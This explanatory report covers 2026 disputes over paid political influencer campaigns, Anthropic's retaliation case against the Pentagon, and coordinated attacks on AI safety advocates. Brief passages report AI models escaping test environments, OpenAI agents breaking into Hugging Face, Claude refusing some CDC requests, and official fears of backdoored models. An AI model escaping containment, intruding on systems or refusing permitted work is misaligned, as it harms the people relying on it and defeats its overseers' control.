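Urban Legend's tracking codes identify the influencer and the campaign but not the client. The firm declined to comment, so evidence about its clients has to come from elsewhere.

The best evidence concerns Build American AI, which one influencer named in a post labelled as an advertisement. Unless the influencer made a mistake, the group very probably paid for that campaign. The label does not connect the group to the other campaigns, and some of those would have been odd for it to fund. Build American AI is the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, a network whose major donors include OpenAI's president, so it had little reason to pay for articles that attacked OpenAI as "woke".

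The link to Innovation Council Action is weaker. Influencers promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the group's senior policy adviser. The group may have paid for the promotion, but Schachtel, his publisher or a donor who liked his work could also have done so.

The evidence that Nvidia paid for the campaigns is mostly that they served its interests. Influencers shared an interview with Huang and the company's letter in favour of open-weight AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. They also promoted its chip sales to China. But Trump had approved those sales, so any group supporting his AI policy also had a reason to pay. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* describes a separate network that promoted Nvidia. Johnston traced that network to an Israeli influence operation, but this does not show who hired Urban Legend.

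Someone may have paid for several of the articles as well as for their promotion. Urban Legend's influencers promoted five articles from Trending Politics, a conservative site, which had filed four of them under "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells advertisements written like its own editorials, published an unsigned article praising the sale of Nvidia's chips. Urban Legend's first link to it appeared within two and a half hours of its publication, which suggests that someone had planned the promotion beforehand. Lyceum launched in June 2026, and every unsigned policy editorial from its first two months was part of an Urban Legend campaign. None of the three publishers responded to Dowdell's questions.

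The advertising records of Upward News and Urban Legend could also identify their clients. Records showing that the same company bought an article from Upward News and a campaign from Urban Legend on the same day would be far better evidence than the article's praise for Nvidia. Dowdell published his data, so other researchers can check his links and look for connections he missed.

### What influencers must disclose

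American law treats influencers who recommend products very differently from those who attack a bill. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, requires people who endorse products to clearly disclose any payment that could affect how much their audience trusts them. Not everyone complies; Gomez Sarmiento (2026) reported in *Was your favorite music influencer paid to post that song?* that some influencers promote songs for money without telling their followers.

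The commission's rules cover commercial advertising, and no federal rule requires influencers to disclose payments for political support on social media, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026). In 2022 the Federal Election Commission updated its rules on internet advertising but left paid influencers out, as ComplianceHub.Wiki notes.

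| Paid message | What the audience must learn | Public record of the payment |
|---|---|---|
| An influencer praises a company's product | That the influencer has a financial connection to the company | Usually none |
| A company buys a television advertisement against a bill | The sponsor's name | Often in the station's public files |
| A candidate's campaign pays an influencer | Nothing under federal law, though a few states require disclosure | Election filings, which may name only the agency |
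| A company or nonprofit pays an influencer to attack a federal bill | Nothing under federal law | Usually none |

Even when a campaign reports its spending, the influencers it paid for can remain unnamed. The Trump campaign reported paying almost $1.8 million in the second half of 2020 to Legendary Campaigns, an affiliate of Urban Legend. Axios asked which influencers received money and what they posted, but Urban Legend did not give specific answers.

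The posts against Mast's bill would have fallen outside election rules anyway, because they were about legislation and not a candidate. Federal lobbying law would not have covered them either, because it requires lobbyists to report their work to influence officials directly but generally does not cover paying other people to mobilize the public.

The gap can be defended on free speech grounds. American courts protect political speech more strongly than advertising, and in 1995 the Supreme Court upheld the right to hand out anonymous leaflets about a local school tax. A badly written disclosure law could also burden people who volunteer for a cause. But a rule limited to paid posts would not affect volunteers, and the court has upheld disclosure requirements for election advertisements and paid lobbyists.

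Some states have set their own disclosure rules for paid political posts. Texas began requiring disclosure in 2024, after Influenceable's campaign for the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton. The ethics commission's lawyer said that at least one business was already paying people for such posts. California has a similar law, but it does little if influencers don't know about it. The Bulwark's *That Political Video You Just Liked Is Probably an Ad* reported that the billionaire Tom Steyer paid influencers $10 a post to support his campaign for governor there without explaining that they had to disclose the payment, and concluded that many of them had probably broken the law.

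Build American AI's videos show why labeling a political message an "advertisement" is not enough. Viewers of a product advertisement can usually see which company is paying. Strahle's followers knew that someone had paid her to praise American AI, but not whether it was a software company, a government agency or a campaign group. A rule requiring the sponsor's name would apply to both sides, since AI safety groups have also paid video creators. Under that rule, Strahle's followers would have learned that Build American AI was the sponsor, but not who its donors were.

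## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the test for government retaliation

The First Amendment forbids government officials to retaliate against people for their speech, so officials who punish a critic may have to explain why, and a court can order them to produce their records. People who pay influencers to attack a bill seldom have to explain their motives. In 2026 Anthropic sued the Pentagon for retaliation. The case brought out more internal documents about motive than any dispute over press coverage, anonymous accounts or paid posts, but two federal courts reached opposite results.

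### Anthropic's two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human decision. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of blocking a prohibited use.

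In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that the lawmakers who wrote surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

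The Pentagon said it did not want the forbidden uses either. WFMD, a Maryland radio station, quoted Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore more about whether a supplier could write such limits into a contract than about what the military planned to do.

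Both sides also argued in public. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all AI contracts, and Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI. When the two men met on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

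### The ban and the attack on "effective altruism"

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

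Hegseth accused Anthropic and Amodei of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and mocked the company's terms of service as "defective altruism". Much AI safety work depends on effective altruist money and staff, so the insult covered many more people than the order, which applied only to Anthropic and its business partners.

Federal agencies began dropping Claude within hours. The president had published the instruction, so there was no need to infer coordination from so many agencies abandoning the same supplier in one week. The State Department told staff in an internal message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP," citing the president.

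Afterwards, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page memo dated Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. It challenged the use of a 2010 law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's posts, before Lin in San Francisco. It took its challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

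### How courts test for retaliation

Someone who accuses the government of retaliation has to show three things:

1. *Protected speech.* The First Amendment protected what the person said or did.
2. *An adverse act.* Officials did something that would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing to speak.
3. *A causal link.* The speech was a substantial motive for what the officials did.

If the person shows all three, the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech, not just that it could have. Suppose a restaurant owner criticises the mayor and inspectors then close the restaurant, citing rats. The owner loses if the inspectors close every restaurant with rats, even if the mayor was pleased by the closure. But if they left worse kitchens open, the rats may have been only an excuse.

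The government argued that Anthropic was only negotiating a contract and had not engaged in protected speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei had given interviews and published essays on how far the government should use AI in war and surveillance, which she considered a matter of great public concern.

The government did not dispute the second element. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with concerns about them.

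Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or customer than when it regulates the public. In employer and customer cases, they weigh the speaker's rights against the government's need to run its operations, in addition to applying the ordinary test. Lin thought this more lenient approach did not apply, because a customer unhappy with a supplier cannot normally forbid other companies to deal with that supplier. She found that Anthropic would win under either approach.

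### The evidence of motive

Most of the argument was about the third element. The best evidence was Michael's memo, because it was the Pentagon's own account of its reasons. He wrote that a manageable negotiation had become an unacceptable threat, partly because Anthropic was using the talks for "public relations" and behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". A company's press interviews have far more to do with whether officials are angry than with whether its software is safe.

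The posts by Trump and Hegseth are slightly more ambiguous. Both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, which could refer equally to its contract demands or its public statements. Lin took the phrase to mean public pressure, because the private negotiations had been polite and Hegseth also wrote in his post about Anthropic's rhetoric, "arrogance" and ideology.

Lin also relied on timing. The two restrictions had been in force for two years without any recorded concern about the supply chain. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute reached the newspapers, and he announced it the day after Amodei's statement. The date of the announcement is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks. Amodei's statement was both a public criticism and a refusal of the contract, and the ban came on the day of the deadline, so officials who cared only about the contract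 would have acted on the same day.

The officials' other conduct was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying the military, and Michael was close to a new contract with the company the day after the designation. By April, senior White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. News reports said the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The government replied that if it had wanted to punish speech, it would not have kept negotiating after Amodei went public. Lin thought the record better fitted a plan to punish Anthropic in public and then quietly make a deal.

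The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found several departures from normal procedure:

- Hegseth announced the result before anyone had written the analysis. Michael's memo followed one business day later.
- Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was in charge of research and engineering, wrote it instead. He said that a reorganisation had given his office the job, but nobody had amended the rules.
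- The 2010 law requires the secretary to determine that milder measures would not work and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth sent six identical letters that mentioned none.
- No law allowed him to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The government conceded this in court.

Officials skip procedural steps for many reasons, including haste and incompetence, so skipped steps alone are weak evidence of retaliation. They are stronger evidence in this case because the skipped steps would have tested whether Anthropic was dangerous.

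The government's explanation also changed. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might well alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. A week later, after Anthropic had explained that it could not access a model once the Pentagon installed it, he wrote only about the risk from future updates.

A plaintiff can show that officials were hostile and still lose a retaliation case. Earlier in 2026, the appeals court above Lin's had ruled for the government in a dispute with a federal employees' union, even though officials had issued hostile talking points with the disputed order. The order had a legitimate basis in national security, and the court concluded that the president would have issued it anyway.

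### The national security case

Michael's memo gave several reasons to doubt that a military could rely on a supplier's AI in combat. AI models are opaque, so testers may miss a hidden bias or a "backdoor" that lets an outsider interfere. A model's behaviour can also get worse after an update. In his view, a supplier that insists on limits stricter than the law is claiming a veto over military operations.

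He also cited Anthropic's conduct. He said its leaders had told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company for permission to go beyond one of the limits. An Anthropic executive later asked another contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. The government's lawyers added that Claude had refused some requests from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

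The replies to these incidents are fairly good. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that he did not object to the operation. The telephone call would have been a way to get an exception, although a commander would understandably not want to wait for it.

In court the government narrowed its argument to future models. It feared that Anthropic might secretly train one to follow the company's own "moral and policy judgments", whatever the contract allowed. The government said that merely declining to buy from Anthropic would not remove this risk, because other contractors could still build Claude into their products. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government also argued the Pentagon had to act too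 quickly to use a milder measure.

On motive, the government's lawyers argued that Amodei had warned about AI for years without penalty, and that the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused its terms. They said officials would have seen the same risk if the company had refused without commenting publicly.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objected to a vital supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

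This is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and Lin said it was free to do so. It is a much weaker reason to call Anthropic a potential saboteur, since the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Anthropic stood out only because it had lost the Pentagon's trust, partly through its public criticism. The argument also doesn't explain why agencies with no role in national security had to stop using Claude.

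### The rulings and where the case stands

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Lin temporarily blocks Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under the 2010 law |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Three judges refuse to suspend the designation under the 2018 law but agree to hear the case quickly |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Lin rules for Anthropic on retaliation and most of its other claims |
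| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | The same three judges uphold the designation under the 2018 law, by two votes to one |

In the March order, Lin (2026) left the Pentagon free to switch to other AI companies. In her August ruling, she found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and had denied it a fair chance to respond before punishing it. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that her final order permanently blocks the measures against Anthropic. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Axios (2026) expected the government to appeal.

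The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that the judges also found no sign that the dispute had silenced Anthropic while the case was pending.

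Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that, during questioning in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wants. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice. In September, Katsas and Rao ruled against Anthropic, and Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Katsas as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk the law covers. He also concluded that Hegseth had not violated any constitutional limit, so Anthropic's retaliation claim failed in that court.

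The rulings differ partly because the laws do. The 2010 law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", a word Lin thought could not describe a stubborn American supplier, while the 2018 law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The D.C. Circuit was also reviewing only the designation under the 2018 law, not Trump's order to every agency or Hegseth's ban on unrelated business. Those broader measures are the best evidence of punishment, because the Pentagon's worries about its own systems cannot explain them. But the two courts also directly disagreed about whether the officials' fear of Anthropic justified a designation.

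Technology companies disliked the September ruling. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the trade association CCIA, criticised it for leaving contractors unsure what might count as a supply chain risk. CCIA had earlier filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Some groups with less commercial interest in the outcome had also supported the company by joining the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). They included the libertarian Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online.

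On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in the second half of November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, but Lin's order prevents the government from enforcing the wider ban.

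### When officials put pressure on private firms

Hegseth tried to punish Anthropic partly through other companies. The Supreme Court had considered this tactic two years earlier in *NRA v. Vullo*. Maria Vullo regulated insurers and banks in New York. After a school shooting in Florida in 2018, she urged them to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered to go easy on unrelated violations by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, if it stopped insuring gun groups.

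The court ruled unanimously that, if these allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not use their power over a company to force it to cut the group off. Judges distinguish persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's tone, the official's authority over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Hegseth's post needed little of this analysis, because it was an order from the head of a department that decides which contractors to hire.

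The court decided *Vullo* at an early stage, when judges must assume the allegations are true. *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided four weeks later, shows how much harder it is to prove them. Two states and five social media users said federal officials had pressed platforms such as Facebook to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. They had many emails between officials and the platforms, and some of the officials' messages were angry.

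They still lost, by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that they had not connected a particular official's pressure to a particular platform's decision to restrict their posts. The platforms had their own rules and reasons for removing false medical claims, and had restricted some of the posts before the officials contacted them. Because the plaintiffs wanted a court order against future pressure, they also had to show that the same thing was likely to happen to them again. The court therefore never decided whether the officials' pressure was unlawful. The three dissenters thought one of the users had shown a sufficient connection.

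Anthropic had much less trouble with causation. Agencies cited the president's order when they cancelled, and one of its business partners switched from Claude to a competitor for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. An advocacy group would usually be in the position of the *Murthy* plaintiffs. If a foundation cancelled a grant a month after a cabinet secretary mocked effective altruism, it might have felt threatened, but it might also have run short of money or lost interest in AI. Any group that lost a donor after officials' attacks in September 2026 or congressional requests for tax inquiries would face the same difficulty.

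### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

A second federal investigation looks much less like retaliation, because it is not limited to Anthropic. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

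These are ordinary subjects for a consumer protection agency. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, for example, and a regulator could reasonably ask whether companies had told customers the truth about their safeguards. The choice of companies also suggests that the inquiry was not retaliation. OpenAI's president funds a campaign against strict AI laws, so a government that wanted to punish safety advocacy would have little reason to investigate his company too. The commission might have included OpenAI to make the inquiry look neutral, but showing that would require separate evidence.

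The same commission has faced a credible charge of retaliation before. In 2025 a federal judge blocked its demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media. The commission's chairman and several of his hires had criticised Media Matters before taking their jobs. Retaliation would be a more likely explanation for the AI inquiry if the officials who opened it had a similar record of hostility towards Anthropic.

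A message that gave Anthropic's support for AI laws as a reason to investigate it, or an instruction from the White House, would be even more useful. Investigators could also compare the demands sent to each company. If the commission asked Anthropic for its correspondence with legislators but asked OpenAI only about safety incidents, the difference would need explaining, as OpenAI's questions to Encode about SB 53 did. It would also matter whether the commission's staff proposed the inquiry before Anthropic fell out with the administration.

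### Anthropic as a company and as an advocate

Even if Anthropic wins in every court, the case will not show that the government campaigned against AI safety groups. Anthropic sells AI, and the dispute began when the Pentagon, a customer, objected to its terms, whereas Encode and PauseAI have no military contracts to lose. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon's plans for AI in war and surveillance, which is a different subject from human extinction or state safety laws.

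Two things hint at something broader than a dispute with one company. Hegseth attacked effective altruism, which suggests that he disliked the movement as well as Anthropic. And in an internal memo leaked to The Information, Amodei told his staff that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because it supported AI regulation. Amodei knew the negotiations well, but he wrote in anger on the day of the ban, as OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, and his opinion is not evidence of what officials had decided.

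The ban may still discourage other people from speaking. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that it threatened to chill professional debate about the technology's risks. That effect would be serious, but officials could cause it without intending to. Establishing a campaign against advocates would require evidence that officials singled them out, such as an order telling agencies to cut off groups that Coefficient Giving funds.

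## Attacks on AI safety advocates after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026

Hegseth insulted effective altruism in February 2026 while punishing a single company. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew worldwide attention to the dangers of AI, and the president, the Pentagon and their allies responded by attacking the wider movement that warns about those dangers. Many other people on X joined in. The officials' part is clear because they attacked in public and repeated one another's message, but it is much less clear whether anyone was also directing critics who seemed to speak only for themselves.

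### From the resignation to the president's posts

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems, so a warning from someone who had worked at both companies was likely to get attention.

- *Tuesday 8 September.* Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees agreed with him in public.
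- *Wednesday 9 September.* Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence.
- *Saturday 12 September.* At 10 a.m. Eastern time, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, timed the replies. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay's direction at 7 p.m. Late that night David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".
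- *Sunday 13 September.* Reporters asked President Trump, who was at his golf course in Ireland, whether AI needed more regulation. "We could put guardrails," he replied, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, but he blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears of things that "won't happen".
- *Monday 14 September.* Trump wrote that AI "taking over the World" was "a HOAX" and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on one of its X accounts.

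Trump said on Sunday that guardrails were possible, but on Monday he wrote that the only one AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). That day he also phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at an All-In podcast conference, and told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over".

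Basu (2026) noted in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had made a similar argument the week before, suggesting that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", a covert operation to manipulate public opinion. Trump may have picked up the idea from them, but he could easily have reached it on his own, since he has called many things hoaxes, from the Russia investigation to climate change.

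The Pentagon posted its slogan on X at 12:31 p.m. Eastern time on Monday, according to the timestamp encoded in the post's web address. This was a little after the president's first posts, which had apparently begun that morning. The White House retweeted the slogan. About five hours after posting it, the same account shared a Fox News interview with Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo against Anthropic in March. Michael said in the interview that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026).

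It is normal for a government department to repeat the president's message within hours. The administration also did not hide that it was running a campaign. On 17 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, wrote that Trump's officials rarely agree about AI policy but were now "in harmony" against effective altruism. Forlini's supporting quotations include Hegseth's complaint about "sanctimonious rhetoric", which he made when he banned Anthropic in February. The officials' hostility therefore predated Coxon's resignation by at least six months, and the resignation gave them a reason to express it again.

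### The reasons officials gave

Their main stated reason was competition with China. Trump told the reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins", and wrote the next day that only China was happy about the conspiracy he described. Sacks argued that organisations linked to effective altruism, which he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex", were pushing for rules that would make the United States less competitive.

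This is a serious argument, and Amodei accepts part of it. In his essay he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's, or those governments would overtake them. He and Trump both want to stay ahead. They disagree about whether advanced AI might do catastrophic harm, which Trump denies altogether.

Fear of China explains why officials opposed a slowdown, but not why they attacked a movement best known for giving money to charity. According to Forlini, Trump and other opponents of regulation hoped to discredit the public's anxiety about AI before it led to laws, and they also feared a slowdown would hurt the stock market. ABC News reported that shares slipped on the Monday morning after Amodei's essay because slower development could reduce demand for chips and data centres.

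Effective altruism was also an easy target for Republicans. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% of its members leaned left, and some members have argued for open borders. A conservative who first looked up the movement that week could have found plenty to dislike without being prompted by anyone.

Trump and Sacks gave incompatible accounts of why the AI companies wanted rules. Sacks suspected regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own regulation to keep competitors out. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If one person had scripted both men's remarks, that person would probably have used only one of these arguments.

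### The memo about Dario Amodei

On 24 September, Axios reported that a memo attacking effective altruism had begun circulating in the White House that week (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*). Axios had obtained a copy but did not name the memo's author, whom it described as a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House.

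The adviser wrote that effective altruists had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that they put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". Some people in the movement do worry about whether shrimp can suffer. In a passage about "the Anthropic knot", the adviser named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among those who built the movement's network. The memo also mentions abortion, veganism and legal protection for "digital minds", but doesn't connect any of these to Amodei.

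Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. She and Dario Amodei have both said that they are not effective altruists, and ties through marriage or funding do not make a person responsible for everything that others in a movement believe.

The memo Axios reported leaves little doubt that someone close to Trump wrote out a case against Amodei. But Axios relies on unnamed sources for the claim that Trump's allies chose Amodei as a target because his politics and his warnings made him an "easy foil". Those sources may well have known, but people who want a company's chief executive to look politically toxic also have a reason to tell a reporter that he is, especially when investors are about to decide whether to buy the company's shares.

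The memo is the closest thing to an internal record in this episode. It is better evidence of planning than any number of similar posts, but unless an earlier draft existed, it came too late to have started the attacks. It began circulating in the week of 21 September, at least a week after Trump's posts and the Pentagon's slogan. Axios reported that the author had written it with Trump in mind, which suggests it was meant to persuade the president rather than to give outside critics talking points. Axios did not report that any critic had received a copy.

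Later descriptions made the document sound more official. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, called it "a White House memo". Jamil (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, a post in the philosopher Peter Singer's newsletter, called it "an internal memo". If government employees had written the memo, it would show that the attack on Amodei was official work. Axios reported only that an outsider wrote it and that people in the White House circulated it.

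### Model Republic's analysis of the backlash

Johnston (2026) made the broadest claim about the September attacks a day after the Axios story. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, he asked whether the attacks were sincere scepticism about a well-funded movement or a coordinated campaign connected to the AI industry, its super PACs and the White House. He published the article in Model Republic, which belongs to his own AI safety nonprofit.

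Johnston worked in three steps:

1. He searched X for keywords and, with the help of AI tools, collected more than 10,000 posts.
2. From these he identified dozens of accounts that were promoting the case against AI safety advocates.
3. He sorted the accounts' posts into nine lines of attack and plotted how often each one appeared.

One line of attack was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult". Another tied AI safety to the "woke left", and a third was that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. A fourth targeted METR, a nonprofit that tests how capable and dangerous AI models are. Johnston found that versions of these arguments had long existed, but that all of them spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. When Johnston published his analysis on 25 September, Coxon's announcement had 173 million views.

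Johnston concluded that an overlapping network of accounts had produced and spread much of the material. It included accounts tied to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast, Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future, the small nonprofit that had campaigned against SB 1047. He called the result "a concerted messaging campaign", but acknowledged that AI safety groups are also well funded and also deserve scepticism.

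He also reported evidence that the industry was not behind all the attacks. Some of the most prolific posters had no known ties to the industry, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few critics on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, dismissed the fears as hype that helps the companies sell AI.

Critics outside Trump's circle also published articles that month. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, argued that the movement's excesses were far worse than the doomerism Trump had complained about. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, blamed the fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) called Amodei's proposals "relatively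 toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was slowing down. In Axios's story about the memo, one of the harshest comments on effective altruism came from a Democratic donor, though the donor had invested in an AI company.

These writers attacked related targets for quite different reasons, as independent critics usually do. Futrelle was partly responding to Trump, and Legum to Amodei, so the same events prompted them too. Their articles don't show that every account in Johnston's collection was independent, because sincere and organised criticism can appear in the same week.

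### Why the spike is weak evidence of coordination

Johnston looked for accounts that were making these attacks and counted how often the same accounts made them. Choosing accounts this way can produce a spike where there was none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 people post about AI, and that each has a 1% chance of attacking effective altruism in any week, whatever is in the news. A researcher who searches one week's posts will find about 50 attackers. On average, fewer than one of them will have attacked the movement the week before. A graph of those accounts would show attacks rising from almost none to about 50, although the number among all 5,000 people had not changed.

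Part of the September spike was surely genuine. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that Johnston cites, suggested that AI had gained more importance to the public in a week than in the previous year. When far more people are talking about AI, more of them will attack those who warn about it. The graphs can't distinguish this increase from an organised one because they include no comparison group, such as accounts that discuss AI policy without opposing regulation.

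The attacks on METR show how one public event can lead different critics to the same target, even an obscure one. Amodei had promised in his essay to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic and had urged other companies to do the same. Anyone who disliked the proposal would soon have wanted to know who the evaluators were. Nine days later, the Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) described METR as Anthropic's preferred evaluator and criticised its chief executive for having advocated open borders. The foundation campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, and it presented AI safety as a new version of that industry. Amodei's essay is an obvious prompt for the article, which also fits the foundation's usual interests. Johnston himself thought the essay had probably drawn attention to METR.

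All nine lines of attack increased together, but these increases are closer to one piece of evidence than to nine. If Coxon's resignation made people argue about AI safety, it would have led them to use all of their arguments.

One would also expect these industry ties without covert direction. It would have been surprising if staff at Leading the Future and Andreessen Horowitz had stayed quiet in the week when the heads of the four largest AI laboratories called for a slowdown. To show that these ties explain the backlash, Johnston would need to know how common they are among everyone who posts often about AI policy. If half of those people work for the industry or for groups it funds, it would be unremarkable for half of the loudest critics to do so too.

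Amplifying a post is even weaker evidence of coordination, since retweets caused the most false alarms in Schoch and colleagues' tests. Johnston's chart of individual accounts also counts posts by day, and a day is enough time for an argument to spread from one popular account to hundreds of others whose owners read it and agreed.

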